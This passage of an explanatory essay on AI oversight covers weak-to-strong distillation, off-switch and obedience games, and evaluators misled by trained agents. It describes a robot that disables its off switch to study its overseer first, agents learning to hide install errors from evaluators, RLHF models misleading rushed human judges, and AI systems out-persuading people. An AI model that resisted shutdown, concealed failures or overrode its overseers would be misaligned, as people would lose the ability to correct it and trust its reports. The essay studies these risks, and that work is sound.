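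| Llama 3.2 (3) | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3.3 (70) | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Every student with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short reasoning, and every larger one did better with long reasoning. The teacher's size had a weaker effect. Only the three smallest students learned more from the small teacher, and one of them by less than a point.

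The small students seem to have copied the manner of long reasoning without the ability to use it, much as an imitator might stack blocks at H's speed without H's steady hands. Training on long reasoning mostly changed how readily students used words such as "wait" and "but". In one example, a small student kept repeating its thoughts and could not stop.

However, the teacher that used short reasoning was as large as the one that used long reasoning, and more than ten times the size of the students that learned best from it. A strong teacher can therefore teach a weak student if its demonstrations are simple enough. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9 when a fifth of the examples used long reasoning and the rest short, better than with either kind alone. These results cover only mathematics, and small students that already specialised in it had less trouble with difficult demonstrations.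 *TraceForge* (2026) proposes to adapt demonstrations automatically by keeping a strong teacher's answer but generating new reasoning in the style of the student's model family, using a critic trained to recognise that style. This has something in common with meeting halfway.

### When the teacher scores the student's attempts

On-policy distillation looks more like direct supervision, because the student writes its own answer and the teacher scores it. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) reports an early test in which the teacher solved 20.5% of a set of school mathematics problems and an untrained student of the same size solved 14.4%. Students that learned from their own attempts outperformed both the teacher and students taught by conventional distillation.

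Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, give the score for each token, which is a word or part of a word:

$$r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token the student wrote, $s_t$ is the text before it, and $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities of writing that token. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher's probability is 0.01 instead, the score is about −3.0.

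In direct supervision, H is supposed to estimate how good an action is, but this score measures only whether the teacher was more likely than the student to write the same thing. A correct step that the teacher would never take gets a very low score. The total score, averaged over the student's answers, is the negative of the KL divergence in the block tower table. Training A to maximise it would therefore favour knocking the tower over.

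The teacher also cannot reward what the student never tries. Zhang and colleagues show that one update changes the probability *p* of the token the student wrote roughly in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*)². For the same score, a probability of one in a thousand therefore changes about 150 times less than a probability of one third, and the student seldom writes such an unlikely token. A larger teacher does not necessarily help. One 1.5-billion-parameter student improved substantially with a teacher of its own size, which other researchers had made by training that student further. It improved little with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, whose preferred tokens it was less likely to write. Direct supervision has the same problem, since H can approve of slow stacking only after A has tried it.

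Scores can look good while the student gets worse. In one case, the student and teacher used different tokens to end an answer. Training discouraged the student from using its own ending but did not teach it the teacher's, so its answers grew longer and more repetitive. The two models still agreed closely about each next token, because the teacher also gave high probability to further repetition once the text was repetitive. Zhang and colleagues call this "spurious agreement". Where the student gives too little probability to the tokens the teacher prefers, their remedy trains it on the teacher's whole range of preferences instead of only a score for what the student wrote. This raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points in mathematics and 2.9 to 3.4 in programming.

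## Which objections depend on who is more capable?

In Christiano's problem, imitation and IRL have difficulties even though H is smarter than A, and partly because of it. Shah called the objections to imitation and IRL "stronger than the arguments against ambitious value learning" in an issue of his Alignment Newsletter, *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*. He considered them stronger because Christiano assumes a smarter H, which ambitious value learning cannot do.

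### Two ways to read the comparison

Shah's reason makes sense if a smarter H makes a method's task easier. An objection that still holds in that case is serious because the method fails even under favorable conditions. But H's superiority may also cause the problem. For example, a beginner can't play a piece the way a concert pianist does, but could copy a less skilled teacher. When an objection depends on H's superiority, we can't infer from it how the method would work with a weaker H.

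We can test which description fits an objection by supposing that H becomes less capable than A. If the objection gets worse, H's greater intelligence was making it less serious, and if it disappears, H's greater intelligence was causing it.

A's inability to copy H disappears once A can do everything H can, because A can then reproduce H's fast block tower perfectly. Greater overall intelligence is not enough, since a program that plans operations better than any surgeon may still have no hands to perform them. The Alignment Newsletter gives this inability as the problem with imitation and IRL. H's superiority therefore causes the objection Shah describes, and his reason for ranking it higher does not apply.

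The information gap gets worse when H is less capable, because if A can fool a brilliant H with a copied picture, it can fool a weaker H more easily. The same is true when a learned reward function or a discriminator evaluates A's work. Shah's reasoning holds here, though the objection counts against direct supervision as well as the two alternatives.

IRL's difficulty with compromises takes a different form depending on H's skill. An expert who always builds perfect towers never shows how much height she would give up for stability. A clumsier builder makes that trade all the time, so her behaviour reveals more about it. But if she can stack only five blocks, she never shows whether she would want a tower of five hundred that blocked her neighbour's light. In both cases, A has to act in situations that H's behaviour does not cover.

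A mistake model is needed only when the machine is supposed to do better than the person, which is also where Christiano expects controlling AI to be hardest. If H is already more capable than A, A improves by becoming more like H, even in H's mistakes. This objection therefore depends on A being more capable than H, the reverse of the gap that makes the block tower hard to copy.

Some objections don't depend on the difference in capability between overseer and system. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to any policy, however skilful, so even making H as capable as possible would not rule out explanations like the anti-rational salad-lover.

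A's uncertainty about what H values also causes problems, whichever of them is more capable. Christiano suggested measuring all outcomes in a common unit, such as a dollar added to H's bank account. Suppose A thinks there is a 90% chance that H values money normally and would pay $10 for option X and nothing for Y. A also thinks there is a 10% chance that H considers money almost worthless and would pay $1,000 for Y and nothing for X. On average, X is worth $9 and Y $100, so A chooses Y because of a possibility it considers unlikely. A unit with a steadier value, such as a mixture of money and H's time, reduces the distortion, but the choice of unit can still affect the decision.

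Shah's ranking is defensible in a narrower sense. He notes in an aside that H could be a person working with AI tools, a team that might be smarter than the system being trained. A project built on this idea can't avoid the block tower problem by choosing a weaker H, because it relies on H's superiority to keep A honest. The objection to imitation and IRL is very strong for such a project, but this has little bearing on ambitious value learning, where the machine is supposed to be more capable than H.

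The table lists the main difficulties for each method when H is more capable than the system and when H is less capable. For ambitious value learning, H is the person whose behaviour the system studies.

| Method | H is more capable | H is less capable |
|---|---|---|
| Direct supervision | H may lack information that A has, and A's judgement of what is good cannot exceed H's | H lacks more of A's information and also makes errors that A can predict and exploit |
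| Imitation | A may be unable to do what H does | A can copy H, but gets no further than H's own level |
| IRL | H never shows the compromises that A must make | H never reaches outcomes that A could bring about, and A may take H's errors for preferences |
| Ambitious value learning | Many utility functions still fit H's behaviour, but H can check A's plans | Many utility functions fit, and A also needs a mistake model to improve on H |

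### The limit that the overseer sets

If the overseer is smarter than the system and also has the system's information, the overseer can judge any plan the system can think of better than the system can. Nobody then has to extrapolate beyond the overseer's judgement, so the designers don't need a theory of how that judgement goes wrong.

The drawback is that A's judgement of what is good can be no better than H's. Suppose H gives a planned reservoir 0.7 and a restored wetland 0.5. Even if A worked out that the wetland would serve the region better, it would still propose the reservoir, because training rewards it for proposals that H rates highly. A might still be far better than H at designing reservoirs, since the limit applies to deciding what is worth building.

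The overseer, H, has to supply predictions as well as values. Christiano points out that no reinforcement learning agent could learn by waiting forty years for the result of each action, so the reward has to include H's forecast of the distant consequences. H can observe the early results before giving a rating, which helps when results come quickly. But if the system, A, proposes basic research that may improve cancer treatment decades later, H has to estimate both how likely that is and how much it matters. Christiano concluded that with an unaided person as H, reinforcement learning would produce only human-level reasoning about long-term consequences or about what is good. He hoped that amplification would raise this limit.

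Comparing actions is easier for H than scoring them, but it doesn't remove the limit. In Christiano's example, an overseer estimates how a cup of coffee affects Alice by predicting her happiness in a year with the coffee and without it, then subtracting. The errors in the two predictions would be much larger than the effect of the coffee, so it is easier to ask directly which choice is better. Two agents can then propose rival actions, each trying to win H's comparison. Neither will settle on an action that H considers clearly worse than another they could think of, but H's standard still determines which proposal wins.

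Ambitious value learning is not limited by people's ability to assess plans, because a correct utility function would score even plans that no person could assess. This is also why it needs a model of human mistakes. Someone who accepts a lower limit can do without that model, which is roughly what narrow value learning offers.

### Capability and good values

In his comparison, Shah says only that H is smarter. Christiano also required H to make good decisions, which greater ability does not guarantee. For example, a skilled fraudster supervising a bookkeeper would spot every concealed payment and give the highest marks to those that best cheated the tax office.

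The iterated-expectations result shows why the second condition is needed. If H rates actions by its own utility function $U_H$ instead of the true measure of goodness $U$, and knows everything A knows, then A's best strategy is to maximise the expected value of $U_H$. This doesn't make $U_H$ any closer to $U$. A more capable H would train A to serve $U_H$ more reliably, which is worse if $U_H$ is bad. When H is a person with AI tools, much of its ability comes from the tools, so the designers need a separate reason to believe that the team's verdicts still reflect what the person cares about.

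Ambitious value learning is supposed to work out what a person values even if she makes bad decisions. But the system then adopts her values, so if it worked perfectly on a cruel person, it would pursue cruel goals with great skill. Both proposals need someone with good values, and making anyone smarter doesn't ensure that their values are good.

### When should a machine defer?

The capability gap also matters within value learning, in models called assistance games, where a machine tries to maximise a person's payoff without knowing exactly what she wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple version to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can carry out its plan immediately and bypass the off switch, propose the plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either allows the plan or switches the robot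 off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person is rational, a robot that is trying to serve her never does worse by waiting for her to allow or stop its plan. It does strictly better if it thinks the plan could be either good or bad for her. This is because she stops exactly the plans the robot would want stopped.

A simplified version shows what happens when she makes mistakes. Suppose the plan is worth +1 to her with probability *p* and −1 otherwise, and she misjudges it with probability *e*, whether it is good or bad. If the robot acts at once, it can expect

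$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

If it waits, a good plan goes ahead when she judges correctly, and a bad one goes ahead when she does not:

$$p(1-e) - (1-p)e = p - e$$

Waiting is better than acting only if *e* is below 1 − *p*, the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. The person therefore has to be more reliable about this plan than the robot's best guess. With *p* = 0.9, she must err less than 10% of the time. Acting is then worth 0.80, while waiting is worth 0.85 if she errs 5% of the time and 0.70 if she errs 20% of the time. If the robot becomes 99% sure of the plan, she must err less than 1% of the time.

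The robot's choice also depends on how harmful a bad plan would be. If a bad plan were worth −100 instead of −1, acting with *p* = 0.9 would be worth −9.1, so the robot would not act on its own. It would wait if the person erred less than about 8% of the time, and otherwise switch itself off. So a robot that knows how bad the worst outcome would be doesn't always have a reason to overrule the person, even if it is more reliable than she is.

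Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also derived a general formula for the gain from waiting, compared with the robot's best alternative:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

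Here *U* is the plan's value to the person, and the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The function π(*U*) is the probability that she allows a plan of that value, and π′ is how quickly this probability rises as plans get better. *C* is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge, and the second is the loss her interference would cause if it were unrelated to the plan's value. As the robot learns more about her, σ² shrinks and the benefit disappears, but the loss remains if she sometimes errs at random.

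Keeping the robot artificially uncertain would preserve its reason to wait, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped the assumptions about normal distributions and random noise, which it described as unrealistic in most cases. It showed that for any beliefs and any kind of human irrationality, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

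### The price of obedience

A robot that always does as it is told can do no better than the person giving the orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines this limit in a repeated game. In each round, a person who knows what she wants orders a robot to do something, perhaps mistakenly. The robot uses her orders so far to estimate what she wants, then decides whether to obey. The paper proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise it sometimes disobeys, which serves her better. In the long run, it obeys only the orders that are best for her.

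The less rational the overseer is, the more she eventually gains from the robot's independence. But her orders are also weaker evidence of what she wants, so the robot takes longer to learn it.

This all assumes that the robot has a correct model of the person. In simulations, Milli and colleagues removed some of the features the person cared about from the robot's model. The robot then disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that followed every order. For example, a robot that considers only a meal's price and preparation time might overrule a woman who orders the expensive dish because she is allergic to the cheap one. When the researchers instead added irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more often than it should have but still did better than one that always obeyed.

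Milli and colleagues also found a way for the robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to take the same action. With a complete model it nearly always would, so frequent disagreement suggests that the model is missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. This protected the robot when features were missing and reduced its performance only slightly when none were. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

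### Fully updated deference

If a robot defers because it is uncertain, it may stop deferring once it has learned enough. This objection is called the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to CHAI, the AI alignment group that Stuart Russell leads at Berkeley.

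The robot also has an option that the off-switch game leaves out. It could disable the switch, study the person for a year, and then decide about the plan itself. If this reduced the chance of misjudging the plan to *e′* and the delay did no harm, the robot's expected value would be *p* − *e′*. Suppose *p* = 0.9, the person errs 5% of the time, and the robot would err 1% of the time after its year of study. The robot could then expect 0.89 by studying first, compared with 0.85 by deferring now. A robot that foresees how much it will learn therefore has a reason to resist being switched off before it has learned anything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged the limitation that the person at the switch is the robot's only source of information in their game.

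The robot defers to people because it thinks their behaviour reflects what is good for them. If designers made it believe that it could learn nothing more by watching people, it would have no reason to let people decide. And if some of its uncertainty could never be resolved, it would average over the remaining possibilities and act as if it had a single fixed utility function.

A robot that had correctly learned what people want could stop deferring to them without harming them by their own standards. The danger comes from a robot that interprets behaviour by a faulty rule, learns all it can and becomes confident of the wrong answer. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI system that tries to satisfy human preferences by filling the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The system is unsure about the colour, so it may accept advice on that, but no answer about colours would make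 it reconsider the paperclips.

Shah's view in the newsletter is somewhat more hopeful. If a person tries to switch the robot off, the robot should treat this as strong evidence that it has been doing something very bad. It might still prevent her from switching it off, but it would stop what it was doing. This works only if the true reward function is among those the robot considers possible, and Shah thought it probably would not be in practice. The objection therefore depends both on the machine expecting to judge better than people do and on the older difficulty of inferring values from behaviour. If the machine knew that people would always judge better, it would have no reason to stop deferring to them.

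### Private information

Even a perfectly rational person may be the wrong one to decide if the machine knows something she does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave each side its own information. In their main example, a woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the code for the job is of a legacy or a modern type. She sees only the version, and the assistant sees only the code. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

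| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks for permission, the overseer should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The best policy therefore sometimes involves running code without asking her, even though she makes no errors and the assistant has exactly the same goals.

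Garber and colleagues proved that the machine can always defer without loss if the person knows everything relevant that it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything that she knows. Both results hold even if neither knows the full situation. Informed oversight also requires a direct supervisor to know what the machine knows, so both approaches depend on who has the relevant information as well as on who reasons better. Communication can supply missing information. If the assistant could tell her the type of code before she decided, she could make every decision herself, and the average would rise to 2.

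However, giving the human somewhat better information can make the assistant defer to her less often. In a variant of the game, the system may be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. When the woman can see only the first digit, the assistant should always ask. When she can see the whole number, it should run one type of code without asking, and their average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. If the assistant asks about only one type of code, she can infer the type from the request and combine this with what she knows about her system. Garber and colleagues also constructed games in which letting the machine send one additional message changes its policy from always deferring to almost never deferring.

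The best policies in these games give the person the highest payoff by definition, but Garber and colleagues argue that she may still have reason to mind losing the final say, because a payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. They also consider a person who ignores what the machine's request reveals, as people often do when they cannot coordinate in advance. Giving her more information can then lower the payoff for both, so a machine that chose what to show her could have a reason to keep her less informed. Their games have a single round, and asking for permission does not lower the payoff. How often such cases arise in practice is an open question.

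## What goes wrong when the overseer is the less capable party?

In late 2026, whether people or machines are more capable depends on the task. AI agents do best where a computer can score the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite tests in which agents beat human experts at improving small language models and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. In their own experiment, they set agents a task that no program can score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, further credit for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as they would any submission.

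The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, presented weak negative results as substantial findings, and left more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT‑5.6 Sol, it failed in nearly all the same ways. People were clearly ahead at this task, although two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question.

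The gap was smaller in judging research than in doing it. The agents had other AI tools review their drafts. Over dozens of rounds, these reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and couldn't turn this useful criticism into a better paper.

People's judgement of research also depends on how much time and knowledge they have. The reviewers in this experiment had worked on the same questions for months, while an ordinary conference reviewer may have a few hours. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. According to Kirgis and colleagues, a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

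AI systems are already better than people at persuading in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems changed people's political opinions more than champion debaters did. This could affect supervision, because an overseer often relies on a system's own account of its work.

### Ratings that mix values with beliefs

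*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and rated the video highly. A high rating for such a video could mean that the evaluator wants the hand to grasp the ball and is wrong about what happened, or that she saw correctly and likes the hand where it is. Training the hand on her ratings as given will teach it to hover in front of the ball.

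To do better, a learner has to separate what the overseer values from what she failed to notice, so it needs a model of her mistakes. Direct supervision seemed to avoid this need by assuming that the overseer was smarter than the learner and fully informed. When the overseer is weaker, training rewards the learner for causing her to make errors that it can predict.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem mathematically. An agent's behaviour produces a sequence of states *s*, and the return *G*(*s*) is how much that sequence is really worth to the evaluator. She sees only an observation *O*(*s*), such as a log file, and from it she forms a belief *B*, which gives a probability to each sequence that might have produced it. When she compares two logs, she tends to prefer the one with the higher expected return. A developer who assumes that she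 saw everything will infer that the value of *s* is

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

This is how good the sequence looks to her. The agent then learns to maximise $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of *G*.

Lang and colleagues define two ways in which a trained agent can go wrong compared with the best possible agent. In deceptive inflation, the trained agent looks better to the evaluator than the best agent does, and she overestimates its behaviour more. In overjustification, she underestimates the trained agent's behaviour less than the best agent's, but the trained agent is worth less to her. For example, a doctoral student overjustifies if she uses a whole meeting with her supervisor to go through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Lang and colleagues proved that if a given state always produces the same observation, and the truly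 best agent does not look best, then an agent that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these failures.

### A hidden error message

In one example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The driver always installs and earns 1 point. Installing CUDA earns another 10, but a failed attempt loses 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failed attempt leaves nothing in the log. The evaluator dislikes this, so a hidden failure loses 6 points instead of 5. If the log mentions only the driver, she can't tell whether the agent stopped there or tried to install CUDA and hid the failure.

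Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and she considers these two explanations equally likely. A hidden failure is really worth 1 − 6 = −5 in total, but to her it looks worth

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-5) = -2$$

A failure that appears in the log is worth −4, and the evaluator can see this. The agent's work therefore looks worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 on average if it hides errors and only 3.5 if it reports them, although reporting is the better policy. The table shows this case and another in which CUDA installs only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a failure was hidden when the log mentions only the driver.

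| What the agent does after installing the driver | Real value, trusting evaluator | Apparent value, trusting evaluator | Real value, suspicious evaluator | Apparent value, suspicious evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the trusting evaluator, the agent learns to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation. Hiding them increases its reward unless she is more than five-sixths sure that a log showing no errors conceals a failure. With the suspicious evaluator, the agent should stop after installing the driver, because CUDA will probably fail. But stopping looks very bad to her, so the agent learns to attempt the installation and report the likely failure. This wasted effort to show that it has nothing to hide is called overjustification.

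Both problems would disappear if the evaluator knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about its consequences. She would know how often the agent hid failures, so her estimates would be right on average even if she never saw a log. A real evaluator doesn't know the agent's policy, and training keeps changing it in response to her judgements.

### What remains unknown when the beliefs are known

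An obvious remedy is to tell the learner what the evaluator believes when she sees each log. The learner can then look for a return function that explains her choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues proved that a function $\tilde{G}$ fits all her choices exactly when

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G'(s) = 0 \text{ for every observation } o$$

Here *c* is a constant, which doesn't affect what the agent should do. *G′* is any change to the returns that some reward function could produce and that averages to zero under her beliefs, whichever log she sees. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity.

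In the software example, the evaluator's choices fit a dangerous set of values she doesn't hold. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely when she sees that log. Success is really worth 10 either way, but she would make the same choices if it were worth 110 with error messages suppressed and −90 without, because the average is still 10. An agent trained on the second set of values would always suppress error messages. More comparisons of logs could not correct this, because the logs are identical in both cases.

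This ambiguity is worse than the one in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), where the candidate reward functions at least favor the same actions in the environment where the learner watched the expert. Here, they favor different actions even in the environment that produced the feedback.

Lang and colleagues tested the remedy in four cases with simulated evaluators. Ordinary training never found the best policy. Training that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found it in three cases, but in the fourth the agent still hid errors. Two of the successes came from a second software example, in which the feedback leaves no ambiguity. Lang and colleagues attributed the other success to luck, because the ambiguity remained. Removing the ambiguity also means that small errors in the model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. If ambiguity remains, even a correct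 model of those beliefs can do harm. In one of their examples, some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the evaluator's limited view would.

### Crediting people with what they thought they saw

Nobody looks at a log and assigns a probability to every possible history of a computer. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, the general properties that people care about, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. Let $\lambda_i(\xi)$ be how strongly feature *i* is really present in a course of events ξ, and $\epsilon_i(o)$ how strongly the evaluator believes it is present when she sees *o*. If $R_i$ is how much she values that feature, then

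$$\text{true value} = \sum_i \lambda_i(\xi) R_i, \qquad \text{her rating} = \sum_i \epsilon_i(o) R_i$$

The repair uses her ratings and beliefs to work out the values $R_i$, and then applies those values to what really happened.

Suppose the overseer cares about whether the hand grasps the ball and whether it scratches the table. In one video, the hand is only in front of the ball, but she is 90% confident that it grasped it. She sees no scratch and gives a rating of 9, so a grasp must be worth 10 to her. In another video, she is sure that the hand both grasped the ball and scratched the table, and she gives it 4, so a scratch must be worth −6. The learner can now correct her first rating from 9 to 0, because the hand grasped nothing.

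The learner has to know what she believes about these videos. Her beliefs can be wrong, but they have to vary enough. If she never saw a video in which she thought the table was scratched, her ratings wouldn't show how much she minds scratches. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the real features of every possible course of events are a weighted sum of the features she believed she saw in the videos. The videos can include simulations made for the purpose, or behaviour simple enough for her to judge correctly.

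The learner needs to know four things before it can begin:

- which features the evaluator cares about
- how strongly each feature is really present in any course of events
- how strongly she believes each feature is present in whatever she sees
- any restrictions on what she might value, such as symmetries that leave her values unchanged.

The second requirement is hard to meet when the work is beyond her ability. If she cares whether a mathematical proof is correct and cannot check it, the learner has to determine whether it is correct. A more capable system might be able to do this, but its designers would still have to connect the result to the right feature. The other requirements also allow circular reasoning. Lang and Forré point out that a model with the single feature "goodness" fits every possible case, but anyone who could specify that feature would already know the values they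 were trying to infer.

They acknowledge that nobody can specify people's features and beliefs exactly. They show that a learner could instead use a broader model that can represent every combination of values and ratings the true model allows, as long as it leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building the broader model from the internal representations of large AI models, but call this a preliminary proposal and did not test it.

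Modelling an evaluator's beliefs is still easier in one respect than modelling her mistakes in general. Developers can show her a simulation in which they know whether the hand grasped the ball, ask her what she saw, and compare her answer with what happened. They can't test a model of her values this way, because they have no record of what she ought to value. The test also works only where developers know the truth. For work that nobody can check, they would have to assume that her errors follow the same pattern.

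### Evaluators under time pressure

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on human feedback makes a model's errors harder for people to detect. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The reward came from a model of human judgements, either about this task or about chatbot answers in general. In the second, the model wrote programs, and the reward came from the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

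The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with up to three minutes for each, and ten engineering and computing students to judge the programs, with up to ten minutes for each. Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the models' accuracy. The table shows how often the evaluators were wrong and how often they approved incorrect work.

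| Task and source of reward | All judgements wrong, before training | All judgements wrong, after | Wrong work approved, before training | Wrong work approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements about this task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, judgements about chatbots | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

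In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading behavior.

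The evaluators paid at least as much attention to the trained model's work. They spent slightly longer on its programs, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. They used the full three minutes on the passages whichever model had answered. The reading task was also within human ability, since the correct answers came from people who had read the same passages without a time limit. The training had exploited what evaluators could not check in the time they had, which did not require a model more capable than people. An overseer who is smarter than the system can be misled in the same way if she has too little time.

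### Persuasion by stronger models

Those models are long out of date. Hackenburg and colleagues used far stronger ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT‑5.4, in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers compared the results with those from a non-political chat. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000.

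The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. After 43 of the debaters had practised against the AI system and studied what it would have written in their place, they still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the non-political chat, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

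The AI system's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the system to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the system did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were very poor at noticing which claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had made things up (correlation 0.05), and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion.

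These participants were discussing political questions with no agreed answer, and nobody had asked them to check the claims, so the experiments don't show how often an AI system could persuade an auditor to approve faulty work. But they do show that people can find a stream of false claims as informative as a stream of true ones, which is a serious weakness in anyone who has to rate a system on its own account of what it did. Limiting how much a system can write to its overseer might help.

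Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading doesn't help an overseer much, because training uses the rating she gives straight after reading the system's work, when persuasion is strongest.

### When people stop looking

Some oversight fails because people stop paying attention to things they could easily have recognised. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which Anthropic published in support of a change to its programming agent, reports a company study in which 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands when the agent asked for permission to run them. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The commands had not become harder to understand, so the decline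 suggests inattention, although the study did not test whether the testers would have recognised the danger if asked directly.

More time and better explanations can help an overseer who is trying and failing to understand a system's work, but they do little for one who has stopped reading. Modelling her beliefs doesn't help much either. If she assumes that every command is safe, she attributes the same features to every command, whatever appears on the screen, and her approvals reveal almost nothing about what she values. She needs fewer requests, shorter sessions or an automatic check that picks out the commands worth her attention.

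## How could the overseer be kept ahead of the system?

Designers could also try to make the overseer more capable as the system improves. In 2014, Christiano proposed starting with a simple AI system overseen by an ordinary person and improving the two together. The system, which he called an approval-directed agent, estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

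### Approval-directed agents

A chess program whose goal is to win looks for the strongest move, while an approval-directed program looks for the move its overseer, H, would think strongest. It therefore plays no better than H can judge, which is also the limit of direct supervision. The advantage is that nobody has to define a goal that would still be right if a machine pursued it to the end. H only has to rate the actions the agent is considering now. Christiano also expected mistakes to do less damage. If H barely looks at the proposals, the agent will do careless work and someone will probably notice, whereas a machine with a badly specified goal might have a reason to hide the problem.

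H's ratings have to reflect how much better or worse one action is than another. In one of Christiano's examples, A is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes H knows whether the bridge will collapse. If H gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, A expects 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for taking a detour, so it crosses. If H instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a collapse and 0.999 to the detour in either case, A still expects 0.99 for crossing but takes the detour because it expects 0.999 for that.

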